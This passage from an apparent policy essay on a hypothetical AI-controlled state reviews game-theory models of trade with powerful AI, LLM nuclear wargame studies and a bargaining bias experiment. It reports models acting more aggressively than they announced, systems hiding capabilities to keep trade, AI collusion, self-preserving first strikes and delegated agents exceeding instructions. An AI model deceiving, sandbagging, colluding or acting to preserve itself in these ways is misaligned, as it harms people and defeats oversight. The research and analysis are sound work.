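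A published specification would still have some value as an early warning, because inspectors who compared versions would notice if the regime quietly removed a promise to respect its neighbours' borders. But states should give the specification much less weight than the regime's observed conduct or the location of its chips.

### Promises with something at stake

*Demonstrating Restraint* also finds that spending money up front does little to show a state's good intentions when that state expects to become overwhelmingly powerful, because an aggressive state would willingly spend the same amount to avoid being attacked in the meantime. By the same reasoning, generous gifts from an AI-controlled regime to its neighbours would do little to show whether it was peaceful or was waiting until it was strong enough to attack.

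A deposit would be better evidence. The regime could place assets with a third party, which would return them only if the regime kept its word. Like any penalty, losing the deposit would deter cheating only while it outweighed the gains. For a regime that was still growing, spare chips held in another country would make a good deposit, since losing them would also slow its growth.

The timing of concessions matters as much as their size. The Agreed Framework left the removal of the spent fuel until late in the process. If the fuel had left North Korea in 2000, when the canisters were ready, North Korea could not have used it to make bombs in 2003. But North Korea had good reason to refuse early removal, because the fuel was its best security against American delays. An AI-controlled regime would be just as reluctant to send its chips abroad early, and it would want something equally hard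 to take back in return. Other states can withdraw recognition, so the regime might prefer the release of frozen reserves, which those states could not recover once it had spent them.

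## Trade with an AI power: three models

Regular trade might give an AI-controlled regime more to gain from keeping its agreements than from breaking them, which would make deposits and inspections less important. Three recent works use game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what others choose, to examine when a powerful AI system would rather trade with people than take what they have. Their conclusions differ, mainly because they disagree on how long the system will need people and what counts as a good result for people. None is about an AI system that governs a country, so they need some adaptation to apply to one.

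### From one fight to repeated trade

The law currently treats an AI system as its developer's property. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that this will make violence likely once AI systems have their own goals and roughly human-level power. A company that finds its system pursuing the wrong goals will want to delete or retrain it, and the police and courts will back the company. A system that can foresee this has a reason to strike first. Threatening it with further penalties would not help, because none would be worse than the deletion or retraining it already expects.

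They model this as a game between two players, humans and AI. Each can attack, which means trying to disable the other permanently, or ignore the other and pursue its own goals.

| | AI attacks | AI ignores humans |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | Humans 1,000, AI 1,000 | Humans 5,000, AI 0 |
| **Humans ignore AI** | Humans 0, AI 5,000 | Humans 3,000, AI 3,000 |

Only the order of the numbers matters. If the AI attacks, humans get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. If the AI holds back, they get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back too. Whatever the AI does, humans do better by attacking, and the same is true for the AI. Both therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they would have got 3,000 each if both had held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Salib and Goldstein accept that other payoffs are possible, and chose these partly because they make peace hardest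 to reach.

A legal right not to be deleted would be a weak remedy. Suppose it raised the AI's payoff from obeying humans who exploit it from 0 to 1,500, and cut the humans' payoff from 5,000 to 3,500. The AI would then rather obey than fight, and humans would rather exploit it than leave it alone. But if exploiting an obedient AI had originally been worth 3,999 to humans instead of 5,000, no such transfer would work. The AI would need at least 1,000 to make obeying worthwhile, which would leave humans with at most 2,999, less than the 3,000 they could get by ignoring an obedient AI. Humans would also be tempted to cancel the right later, because everything it gave the AI came from them.

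Trade can make both sides richer. Salib and Goldstein therefore propose giving AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damage, as companies can. An AI system could then develop a vaccine, for example, in exchange for computing power to use as it liked. If either side failed to deliver, the other could go to court.

In their model, each exchange gives both sides 3 units, and trade can continue until one side attacks, which ends the game. A successful attack is still worth 5,000, but 1,667 exchanges are worth more. A contract not to attack would be useless, since a successful attacker would leave nobody to sue it and no court to hear the case. Each side keeps the peace because it wants the gains from future exchanges.

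This calculation values an exchange years from now as much as one today. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting the future would generally just mean more exchanges were needed, but it could also make trade worth less than an attack however long it lasted. If each side values the next exchange at a fraction δ of the present one, endless trade is worth 3 ÷ (1 − δ), which exceeds 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. If they trade weekly, each can discount an exchange a year away by no more than about 3%. A system that expected humans to shut it down soon would not be that patient, and trade would not restrain one that expected to have no use for humans in a few years.

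Even between patient traders, a side that expects an attack does better by attacking too. Suppose lasting trade is worth 6,000 to each side and they choose once between trading and attacking. Each will trade only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to trade. If trade is worth 10,000, that threshold falls to about 17%. Salib and Goldstein think legal rights would also help with this problem, because granting them publicly would be evidence that humans intended to trade.

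They also cite evidence that trade discourages violence among people. In a 1999 review, about twice as many studies linked trade with peace as found the opposite. In a randomised trial, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares were more likely to vote for peace. But that trial changed how people voted, and an AI-controlled regime would not answer to voters.

### A government as the trading partner

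Salib and Goldstein note that their model is mainly about decisions inside a country, where ordinary law constrains people. Recognition would give a foreign AI-controlled regime much of what they propose, because a recognised government can normally own assets abroad, make contracts and sue in foreign courts. A government without recognition may lose access to its own reserves, as the dispute over Venezuela's gold showed. A law that validated the regime's ordinary transactions without recognising it could also let it hold money and sue over commercial debts.

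At home, the regime would already have far more than these rights. Salib and Goldstein would deny AI systems any right to improve themselves, to keep their activities private or to copy themselves without oversight, because each could upset the balance of power. A regime with its own territory could do all three without permission. Salib and Goldstein would let AI systems keep their contracts and property only while they did not use their wealth to become more dangerous. States could put a similar condition in a trade agreement, but they would need inspectors to enforce it.

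Foreign sellers would have trouble enforcing their contracts. The regime would control its own courts, and a court elsewhere could seize only assets the regime kept abroad.

Small deals can survive without a court to enforce them. In Salib and Goldstein's example of a sale without an enforceable contract, each side gets 3 if both are honest, a side that cheats an honest partner gets 5, and each side gets 1 if neither delivers. If cheating once ends honest trade for good, honesty is the better choice whenever each side values the next exchange at least half as much as the present one. Making trade worth more than a successful attack takes much more patience.

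The threat to stop trading works only if the regime cannot find another partner. The model has a single human player, so an AI that cheats loses all its trade. A real regime that defrauded one country could buy from another, as Rhodesia kept getting oil through South Africa. It could also attack a small neighbour and keep trading with everyone else. For trade to keep the peace, governments would have to agree in advance to suspend it together after an attack, and tell one another about unpaid debts.

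### What would it still need from people?

An AI system has a reason to keep trading with people only while they can supply something it wants. Salib and Goldstein exclude systems so powerful that they "may simply not need anything from humans". But they argue that an AI system could outperform people at every task and still gain by trading with them.

A tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her own tax return in half an hour, but she would lose $500 in fees. She saves money by paying an accountant $300, even though the accountant takes twice as long. Economists say the accountant has a comparative advantage. Similarly, an AI system with valuable uses for its chips might pay people to maintain its machines.

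Whether this works depends on what the system is short of. People do not need advanced chips to live, so a system short of chips can employ them without competing with them for chips. They do need energy, so a system short of energy might do better by taking theirs. This is a good reason to restrict a regime's chips and leave its electricity supply alone. An embargo on power equipment could put the AI system in competition with the population for electricity.

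### Trade, steal or ignore

Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, argues that an AI system much stronger than any human government would often still have reason to pay for what it needs. His example is a system that needs zinc to make paperclips and places no value on people.

He starts with a system that humans can still punish. It will buy the zinc if it expects the punishment for stealing to leave it worse off than paying would. Humans will only punish it if doing so costs them less than accepting the theft. For example, if a theft would cost a country $10 million, the threat is credible when recovering the zinc and punishing the system would cost $4 million, but at $12 million the system can steal without expecting punishment.

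An AI-controlled regime could exploit this through a series of thefts, each too small to be worth punishing. A country that expected more thefts might still punish the first one to deter the rest, but Thompson's game has only one round. The game also treats humans as a single player. Sanctions on Rhodesia imposed heavy costs on Zambia and Mozambique, so a sanction can be worthwhile for the world and still leave the regime's neighbours worse off. Compensating them would make the threat of sanctions more credible.

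Next, Thompson assumes that the system is too strong to punish but that people can move to the territory of a rival AI that takes less. If the system takes everything, people will leave and it will get little afterwards. For example, suppose it can either take 10 this year and 2 in every later year, or take 6 every year and leave people enough to stay. It will choose the second option if it values a gain next year at least half as much as the same gain now.

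People who cannot leave have some protection too, because they will produce less if they expect to lose everything. A patient system will therefore tax them moderately, as a dictator who expects to stay in power might. This model fits an AI-controlled regime's relations with its own population better than its relations with other states. Neighbours that accepted emigrants would give the regime a reason to tax less, provided it needed people's work and could not close the border.

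Thompson expects AI systems to be patient because they can be restored from backups. That is plausible for a secure ruler, but backups offer little protection against an invasion that destroys the data centres, or against replacement by a system with other goals. A regime that expected foreign troops within a year would have good reason to take what it could before they arrived. Thompson also warns that training AI systems to care only about the near future, which some researchers propose as a safety measure, could make a powerful system more predatory.

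### Payment in advance

In Thompson's bleakest case, humans can neither punish the system nor escape it, and it deals with them only once, so it gains nothing by keeping them productive. If they produce a surplus, it will take it. They therefore produce only enough to live on, which leaves the system with three choices:

- steal what little they have
- ignore them and use its resources elsewhere
- pay them in advance to produce more

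Stealing is the worst of these options for the system. It will pay in advance if the zinc, even after the wait, is worth more to it than the alternative. For example, if zinc today is worth 10 and the alternative is worth 8, it will pay as long as waiting reduces the zinc's value by less than a fifth. Otherwise it will ignore the people, who stay poor but keep what they have. Thompson adapts this from the economist Peter Leeson's model of banditry in precolonial west central Africa.

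People would also have to keep their side of the bargain. In the model, they deliver the zinc because the system would otherwise seize what they have left. But the model ignores the work they would save by not delivering, so a cautious system would probably pay in instalments. The payment should also be something the system cannot take back once it has the zinc, such as a vaccine formula, which people cannot be made to unlearn. Gold would be unsuitable because the system could seize it.

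This argument is more useful to foreign states than to people living under the regime. Workers in another country can refuse to make chips until the regime has paid, whereas the regime might force its own population to work. Thompson considers slavery and argues that a patient system would keep its slaves healthy and educated if that made them more productive, but they would still be slaves. Refusing to produce also does not protect land, ore or existing factories.

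Countries that export chips could apply the idea by making chips to order and shipping them only after payment, which would leave no large stocks to steal. They would still face Pogge's objection that the regime may be paying with wealth that belongs to its people.

### What humans get if talks fail

Thompson asks whether people can avoid losing everything. Mohseni asks whether they would be at least as well off as they were before AI existed, which is a much higher standard. The answer depends on three quantities:

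- **The disagreement point** is what each side is left with if bargaining fails. An AI system could lower it for humans without any violence, by outbidding them for land and energy.
- **The AI's independence, θ,** is the fraction of its productivity that it would keep without human labour, institutions and infrastructure. At θ = 0 it depends on people completely, and at θ = 1 it does not need them at all.
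- **The cost of conflict, γ,** is the output the AI would lose if bargaining failed, as a fraction of what it could produce with all the world's resources and full human support.

An AI system that cares nothing for people will give up resources only for what it gains in return. Human support is worth a fraction 1 − θ of its output, and avoiding conflict saves it γ. The share of resources it leaves to humans must therefore be less than 1 − θ + γ.

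Mohseni calculates human welfare as 1 − *e*^(−*sx*), where *x* is the humans' share of resources and *s* is how productive those resources are in human hands. Before AI, humans had everything, so both were 1. They are equally well off whenever *s* times *x* equals 1. If AI makes resources four times as productive, humans need a quarter of them to match their earlier welfare. Suppose that sustaining human labour and institutions takes no more than that quarter. The conditions for a deal that leaves humans better off than before are then:

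| AI's independence (θ) | Value of human support to the AI (1 − θ) | Cost of conflict needed (γ) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | None |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | More than 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | More than 0.15 |
| 1 | 0 | More than 0.25 |

Exchange alone can therefore keep humans above their earlier welfare only while θ is below 0.75. At full independence, humans would stay above that level only if conflict would reduce the AI's output by more than a quarter. Greater capability does not directly change the 0.75 limit, because it raises the AI's output in the same proportion with or without human support. Capability still matters indirectly, because Mohseni assumes that θ rises and γ falls as AI improves.

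Meeting these conditions makes a good deal possible but does not guarantee one. Suppose θ is 0.5 and human workers need only a tenth of the resources to keep working. An AI with nearly all the bargaining power would offer them that tenth if a breakdown in talks would leave them with even less. At four times the old productivity, they would have about 52% of their earlier welfare.

If humans had no leverage left, they would depend on the AI's goodwill. Mohseni finds that if the AI's appetite for resources had no limit, it would have to care about humans almost completely as it became more capable. Less concern would be enough if that appetite could be satisfied.

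Mohseni recommends monitoring how much AI systems depend on people as well as how capable they are. Foreign governments could find out who repairs an AI-controlled regime's power stations, where it gets its chips and how far its output falls when a shipment is late. The regime could use its stocks during a short interruption, which would make it look more independent than it was. Rhodesia's imported machinery, for example, took about ten years to wear out.

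Ensuring that an AI would lose a lot in a conflict is more dangerous. Salib and Goldstein mention a possible "dead hand" system, which would destroy resources the AI valued if it took over. A milder version might be to export chips that stop working unless the supplier renews permission. This would give suppliers considerable leverage, but a false alarm could shut down hospitals that use the same chips.

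### Three standards of success

The models differ as much in what they count as success as in what they assume about AI.

| | Salib and Goldstein | Thompson | Mohseni |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of the AI | Roughly human-level, broadly defined | From punishable to far stronger than any government | Any level |
| Why it deals with people | Lasting trade is worth more than an attack | It wants what they will produce in future | It needs their support or fears the cost of conflict |
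| What counts as success | Peace | People avoid losing everything | People are better off than before AI |
| When dealing fails | It no longer needs people, or either side expects an attack | It is impatient, and people can neither punish nor escape it | θ is too high and γ too low |

If people kept half their earlier welfare, Thompson would count the outcome as a success and Mohseni as a failure. Their conclusions are compatible, but a government that cited only Thompson's could present a very bad deal as a good one.

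Mohseni disagrees with those who rely on comparative advantage, arguing that it shows only that people add something, so θ is below 1. What they add must also be worth more than the resources they need. If people added 10% to an AI's output and needed a quarter of the resources to live as well as before, their work would have some value but would not pay for their old standard of living. This is a good reply to anyone who expects trade to keep people prosperous. It is a weaker objection to Salib and Goldstein's main claim, since an AI system might keep the peace with people it paid badly.

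Thompson's argument also weakens as the AI's independence grows, because refusing to produce is no threat to a system that can make everything itself. He suggests that people could pay such a system to limit harms such as pollution, but it is unclear what they could offer it.

A new AI-controlled regime would probably import its chips and rely on human engineers, so all three models give other states some reason to trade with it. But that reason could last for a shorter or longer time depending on what they sell, because chip-making machines and repair robots would raise θ. Exporters would therefore do better to sell things the regime uses up, such as rented computing time, than things that let it replace its suppliers.

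The people who benefit from this leverage may not be the ones who need it most. Mohseni shows that if an AI can get the same input from any of several similar groups, the groups will undercut one another until each gets only its disagreement point. A country that made irreplaceable chip equipment could grow rich from trade with the regime while the regime's own workers, who are interchangeable, got very little. If foreign governments wanted better treatment for those workers, they would have to make it a condition of sale and probably accept a lower price.

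### Deals that exclude people

AI systems might prefer to trade with each other. Suppose one AI-controlled regime has plenty of energy and another has chip factories. Each would depend on a trading partner, but neither would need a human one. Foreign governments that measured each regime's independence separately would then overestimate human leverage, so they would have to estimate what the two could produce together.

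Agreements between AI systems could also remove the protection that competition gives people. Thompson acknowledges that if AI systems colluded, people would have no better alternative and would in effect face a monopoly. Mohseni finds that competition among AI systems can raise the human share to at most 1 − θ, and notes that copies of one model, or systems run by one developer, may bargain as a single party. Salib and Goldstein likewise treat copies as one decision-maker if they share goals and can coordinate.

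The strongest reason to doubt that such an alliance would last is that each member could gain by breaking it. A regime that offered human engineers and suppliers slightly better terms could draw them away from its partners. Human cartels often break up this way, but AI systems that could inspect one another's programs, as in DiGiovanni's model, might be better at detecting and preventing such defections. Other states could encourage regimes to stay out of an alliance by offering them better terms, and could forbid buyers to resell chips to a regime that had joined one.

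### Barriers to a deal

Trade would also face the commitment problem Goldstein describes, since it may be impossible to hold a growing AI system to its promises. In Mohseni's version, humans can halt the AI's development after a first period and keep the terms they have. They will do so if they expect worse terms later, even when another division would have made both sides better off.

An AI system that cares somewhat about people can make this problem worse. It may give them a good deal at first, which leaves them with more to lose if they let it become stronger. In Mohseni's numerical example, moderate concern for people makes an inefficient halt more common, and only a very high degree of concern removes the problem. Trading partners might therefore be keener to freeze an AI-controlled regime's development if it treated them well, even if it meant to continue doing so.

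Hidden capability is another barrier. Suppose states would stop selling chips to any regime whose AI system passed a certain level of ability. A system above that level would gain by appearing weaker, whatever its intentions. In Mohseni's model, it hides its ability if it loses less by hiding than the value of continued trade multiplied by the chance of escaping detection. If continued trade is worth 100 and inspectors have a 30% chance of detecting the deception, the system will hide its ability as long as it loses less than 70 by doing so.

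If very capable systems are fairly rare, all of them will then hide their capabilities, and tests will not reveal which systems are capable. Catching a system hiding its capabilities would also be poor evidence that it was hostile, since a friendly system would have had the same incentive to hide them.

Mohseni therefore advises against basing a decision to halt on capability alone. States could make chip sales depend on conduct as well, such as whether the regime admitted inspectors and paid its debts. They could also offer better terms to a regime that disclosed a new ability than to one that concealed it. This would work only if the regime expected to keep enough of its trade after disclosing, so states could not answer every disclosure with an embargo.

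## Simulated crises and bargaining experiments: how AI counterparts behave and are treated

The theories of war and trade described so far assume that an AI system will do whatever best serves its goals. Experiments with large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, give some idea of what existing systems do when a prompt puts them in charge of a country. Stanford HAI (2024), Stanford University's AI institute, describes an early wargame in which all five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict. Later studies have looked for the causes, and one has tested how people bargain with a partner they believe is an AI.

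### What makes a model favour invasion

Chupilkin (2025), in *The Prompt War*, told a model that it led a nuclear-armed country and asked it to rate, from 0 to 100, whether it would order an invasion. He wrote five scenarios:

- a pre-emptive war over suspected weapons of mass destruction
- an air campaign to protect civilians
- an attack on a neighbour that was leaving the country's sphere of influence
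- an attack on a self-governing island that the country claimed
- the defence of such an island against another power

Each scenario included seven facts, such as likely casualties, each set either high or low. This gave 128 versions of each scenario and 640 in all. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, a cheap model from 2024, answered each version 100 times.

The average score was 35, and about a fifth of the answers were above 50. Strong public support at home raised the score by 26 points, and a good chance of quick victory by 23. Negative consequences had much less effect. International condemnation lowered the score by 9 points, heavy military losses by 8, economic damage by 7 and civilian deaths by 6.

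Condemnation was the most effective of the costs, but public support and likely victory together outweighed it by about five to one. This result therefore gives only weak support for using collective non-recognition to restrain an AI-controlled regime.

Chupilkin also ran the sphere-of-influence scenario on four other models. The table compares two of them with GPT-4o-mini and shows how many points each fact added to or subtracted from the score.

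| | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong domestic support | +26 | +1 | +19 |
| Good chance of victory | +25 | +2 | −8 |
| Closing window of opportunity | −1 | +2 | +19 |
| Universal condemnation | −9 | −2 | −8 |
| Heavy military losses | −5 | −1 | −17 |
| Average score | 33 | 2 | 39 |

The models differed too much in these figures to support Chupilkin's description of the results as remarkably consistent, and one model's behaviour would have been a poor guide to the others'. GPT-4o almost never favoured invasion. A closing window of opportunity, the usual motive for a preventive war, hardly affected GPT-4o-mini but was the strongest influence on Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

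The wording of one scenario also casts doubt on its result. Every prompt ended by asking whether to invade Country B, but in this scenario Country B was the partner that had asked for help. The scenario had the highest average score, 43, but it is unclear what action the model's answers supported.

### Twenty-one nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had newer models play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. He used OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

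On every turn, each side assessed the situation and predicted the other's move. It then announced what it intended to do and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. The simulation sometimes replaced a nuclear-level action with a more extreme one, and only the side whose action was replaced knew it was an accident.

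In 95% of the games at least one side reached the level of limited nuclear use, and in 76% at least one reached the level of strategic nuclear threats. Payne describes the first figure as tactical nuclear use, but some options above that level are threats, so actual use may have been less common. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two an accident turned a lesser nuclear action by GPT-5.2 into a full attack.

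Eight of the options involved some concession, and no model chose any of them, even when it was losing. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear threats and strikes.

Payne's comparison of announcements with actions is the closest these experiments come to measuring kept promises:

| | Did roughly what it announced | Went further | Did less |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 75% | 10% | 15% |
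| Claude Sonnet 4 | 72% | 18% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 24% | 26% |

Claude's actions matched its announcements 84% of the time at low levels of conflict, but at higher levels 60–70% of its actions were more aggressive than it had announced. Payne reads this as a strategy of building trust to exploit it later.

Part of the pattern may come from how Payne measured it. In his overall figures, an action counted as a match if it was within 50 points of the announcement on a scale that ended at 1,000. The conventional options were close together on that scale, so a side could announce limited sanctions, open fire with artillery and still count as keeping its word. The nuclear options were mostly 75 points or more apart, so going a single step beyond the announcement counted as a breach. If Payne used the same rule for the results at each level, Claude was probably less honest at low stakes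 than it looked.

An AI-controlled regime could nonetheless behave as Payne describes. Its neighbours would then learn little about how it would act in a crisis from years of seeing it pay on time and respect fishing limits.

### The effect of a deadline

GPT-5.2's behaviour changed most when a game had a deadline. Nine games had no time limit beyond a general maximum of 40 turns, and twelve had a limit of 12 to 20 turns. Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games against other models and rarely reached the level of nuclear use. With a deadline, it won six of eight and reached that level every time.

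GPT-5.2's opponents were slow to detect its change in behaviour. In two games with deadlines, Gemini cited GPT-5.2's habit of not carrying out its threats just before GPT-5.2 launched its final nuclear attack. In one of these games, GPT-5.2 had shown restraint for 18 turns.

Payne accepts that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the rest of the scenarios, which also described different threats. Still, the result is a good reason to be careful with ultimatums. If other states told an AI-controlled regime that they would remove it on a certain date, its earlier restraint might be a poor guide to what it would do the day before.

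### Did the models escalate, or did the game make them?

The rules of Payne's game rewarded escalation. The side that took the more extreme action gained territory in proportion to how much more extreme it was, and a large enough lead won the game. Threats against cities counted for much less until one side had used a nuclear weapon. The prompts also encouraged escalation, one with the statement that the side that hesitated faced "total annihilation" and another with the statement that "all options must be considered".

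These rules also explain some of the refusal to concede. Payne designed the contest so that one side's gain was the other's loss, which left little or no bargaining range. A model that never gave way here might still accept a deal that makes both sides better off, but the game included no such deals.

*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a small test of this explanation by two analysts at Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. AI players led two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute, and could write their own moves instead of choosing from a menu. When the players set their own aims, they avoided war. They avoided it again after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. But when League and Dawson told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons.

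League and Dawson suspect that the objective caused the escalation. They ran each version only a few times, and they cannot say whether their first two games were calmer than Payne's because there were no set goals or because there was no menu.

*I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) attributes the models' behaviour to their training texts. Published writing on nuclear strategy covers threats and resolve far more than accepting defeat. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and express their doubts in private meetings that are absent from the training data.

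Both explanations could easily be true, but they have different implications for an AI-controlled regime. If League and Dawson are right, foreign governments should concentrate on finding out what objective the system is pursuing and who set it. If Panda and Reddie are right, even a system with modest aims could handle a crisis badly, and so could any other system that learned from the same books.

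Panda and Reddie also object that games between language models are evidence about language models, not about how humans would behave in a nuclear crisis. This is a strong objection to using the games to plan for human wars, but it is weaker here, because other states would need to predict how an AI system would behave.

### How much depends on wording

A study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, and the company Scale AI shows how unstable the models' answers are. For *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) wrote 151 scenarios and varied the country the model was advising and the sentences that set the scene. They gave each of the resulting 9,514 prompts to each of eight models five times.

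In the escalation scenarios, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of answers, so neither is their usual response to a crisis. This is compatible with Payne's 95%, which counts a whole game if either side reached the nuclear level on any turn.

When the same escalation prompt was run five times, all five answers agreed only 43% of the time, although the order of the options also varied between runs. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. Adding sentences that said the country's survival was at stake and mentioned a nuclear strike increased how often three models chose them.

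The North Korean result suggests that the same AI system might govern two countries differently because of what its training data contained about each. A foreign ministry testing a copy of a regime's system should therefore put it in charge of a simulation of that particular country, with its real neighbours and history.

The language used can also affect whether a model launches a nuclear strike. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) asked nine models to advise a country that could destroy a defenceless opponent without risk of retaliation. In the version where the country was already certain to win, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of the English runs and none of the Japanese ones. Gemini Pro 3.1 launched in 53% of the English runs and 13% of the Japanese ones. Five other models, including GPT-5.2, launched in most runs whatever the language.

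Touchent then kept the prompt in English and told Claude which language to reason in. Claude launched in 93% of runs when told to reason in English and 37% when told to reason in Japanese. The rise to 93% from 40% without the instruction is just as striking, because the prompt was already in English and the only change was telling Claude to do all its analysis in that language.

A tendency that survives repeated runs and changes of wording is still useful evidence about a particular model, and four of the models Touchent tested launched in at least 83% of runs in every language and scenario. But he presented the decision as a move in an academic game, because several models refused to answer when he asked about nuclear use directly. The same models might be far more reluctant if they believed the weapons were real.

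### From a prompt to a government

The models in these experiments risked nothing of their own. GPT-5.2 did not lose its computers or its access to chips when a game ended, but a system that governed a country could lose both in a war. That risk might make the system much more cautious than the simulated leaders. It might also make it more dangerous, since a system that acted to preserve itself would have a reason to strike before other states removed it.

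A ruling system would also have lasting memories, lasting commitments and years of experience with the same foreign governments. Payne's games lasted 40 turns at most, and the models saw only a short record of their opponent's actions. "No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos," Payne said in Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026). An AI-controlled regime in a nuclear-armed country would have control of those weapons, and no experiment has come close to reproducing that situation.

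Models can also repeat history instead of responding to the situation. In League and Dawson's simulations of the Napoleonic wars, France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever had happened earlier in the game. A takeover by an AI system would have no precedent for a model to repeat, so a model's behaviour in familiar crises might be weak evidence of how it would act afterwards.

Tests before release could provide a different kind of evidence. If a developer found that a new model did not reliably stay within set limits, that would be a failure to obey the people in charge of it. But a model could overstep its instructions without being inclined to break agreements with other states.

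The finding would still matter in negotiations with an AI-controlled regime. The governing system would probably delegate much of its work to other AI systems. Even if it meant to honour an agreement, those systems might exceed their instructions, for example by entering a neighbour's computer networks during a routine task. An agreement would need a quick way to report such incidents and a rule that made the regime responsible for them. Nobody in an AI-controlled country would be able to hold the system back after bad test results, as a developer could.

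### Bargaining with a partner labelled AI

How people behave towards an AI counterpart also affects whether they can reach a deal. *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026) analysed the choices of 2,234 people in the United States who played an online game in groups of three. All the players were human, but the screen labelled some of them as AI. Each player could see the other two players' labels but did not know their own.

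In each of ten rounds the group had two minutes to divide 12 points. Any two players could agree on a division and leave the third with nothing, or all three could agree. A point was worth about 25 pence at the start of a round and lost value steadily until it was worth nothing. One round, picked at random, determined each player's bonus.

In groups with both labels, players labelled AI earned about 18% less than those labelled human. Godazgar and colleagues had registered five predictions in advance:

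| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| Players labelled AI earn less | Supported: £0.73 a round, against £0.88 |
| Players prefer human partners | Partly supported: given one opponent of each kind, players labelled human made 63% of their two-player deals with the human, and players labelled AI made 53% |
| AI opponents get lower opening offers | Supported: about 0.7 points lower |
| Players keep more for themselves in two-player deals with an AI | Not supported: 5.4 points, against 5.3 with a human |
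| The penalty is smaller if the AI represents a human | Little evidence: the gap was £0.15, against £0.16 for an independent AI |

Players labelled AI took part in nearly as many deals as the others, so most of the gap came from the worse terms they got. The gap was almost twice as large in groups where most players were labelled human, and it did not clearly shrink over the ten rounds.

The experiment cannot show why people offered less. They may have expected an AI to accept a lower offer, or thought that it deserved less. Godazgar and colleagues cite other studies in which the penalty was smaller when the AI behaved fairly. Strangers playing for small sums are also very different from diplomats with instructions and advisers, and the players labelled AI had no armed forces.

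But if governments had the same bias, it could prevent agreements that would benefit both sides. In Goldstein's model, if two sides are equally strong and war would destroy a fifth of the prize, each can expect 40% of the prize from fighting and needs more than that to prefer peace. Suppose a government would offer a human rival 45%. If it offered an AI-controlled regime 18% less than that, the offer would be about 37%, and the regime would do better to fight. The bias might be stronger at a conference where one such regime faced many human governments.

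The penalty would also give an AI system a reason to conceal its role by acting through human ministers. Describing the AI as someone's representative did little or nothing to help the players who had that label, so a regime that openly presented its system as the president's delegate might get no better terms. It would do better if nobody knew an AI was involved. States that wanted such regimes to be open about who governed would therefore have to make sure that regimes that disclosed an AI's role still received fair offers.

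Negotiators could check themselves for this bias by writing down what they would offer a human government with the same strength and record. They might still have good reasons to offer an AI-controlled government less, such as promises that are harder to verify, but they would have to state those reasons and decide how much each should lower the offer.

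## Venezuela and Cambodia: removing a regime by force

If bargaining with an AI-controlled regime failed, or looked hopeless from the start, some governments would want to remove it by force. But a successful attack may not change which party governs or which government other states recognise. In January 2026 American forces seized Venezuela's president in less than half an hour, but eleven months later his party still ran the country. In January 1979 Vietnam drove Cambodia's murderous Khmer Rouge from power, but the United Nations continued to seat their diplomats.

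### The law on force

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter prohibits members from threatening or using force against any state's "territorial integrity or political independence". There are two exceptions. The Security Council can authorise force, and Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Many governments also accept self-defence against an imminent attack. In both situations, self-defence must be necessary and proportionate.

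A state may also lawfully use force in another country if that country's government consents, so a dispute over who governs the country can become a dispute over whether foreign troops have invaded it.

### Recognition as a form of intervention

International law also prohibits intervention, which covers more than force. A state may not coerce another over matters the other is entitled to decide for itself, such as its political system. Hasar asks when recognising a rival government, or refusing to recognise the one in control, breaks this rule. He finds that a statement of recognition is not coercive in itself. It becomes unlawful when a state uses it to deny another state its rights, as with Afghanistan's frozen reserves. These rights include access to property abroad, control of its embassies, immunity from foreign courts, and the power to decide which foreign troops stay on its soil.

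Niger is his example of the last of these. After a coup in July 2023, the junta told France to withdraw its soldiers and its ambassador. France refused because it still recognised the ousted president, Mohamed Bazoum, who had consented to their presence. Hasar thinks the refusal was probably unlawful, though Pavlopoulos's preference for constitutional claimants would favour France. A foreign garrison in a country that an AI system had just seized would face the same dispute on the first day, and its commander would have to act before lawyers had settled it.

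Recognition can also be unlawful before it has any practical effect. In July 2011 a group of states recognised the rebels as Libya's government while Qadhafi's forces were still fighting, and in the same statement planned how to finance them. Hasar argues that recognition can count as intervention if its purpose is to incite the overthrow of a government. A state that recognised a human resistance movement during a war against an AI-controlled regime could therefore be accused of intervention even if it sent no weapons.

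### How recognition led to the seizure of Maduro

The United States stopped recognising Maduro on 23 January 2019, when it recognised Guaidó. It then treated Maduro as having no head-of-state immunity, indicted him on drug charges and offered a reward for information leading to his arrest. The opposition's own assembly removed Guaidó in December 2022, and the United States continued to recognise that assembly. After Venezuela's disputed election in July 2024, the United States recognised the opposition candidate, Edmundo González, as the winner, according to Opinio Juris' *Venezuela Beyond the Use of Force and Maduro’s Immunity* (2026).

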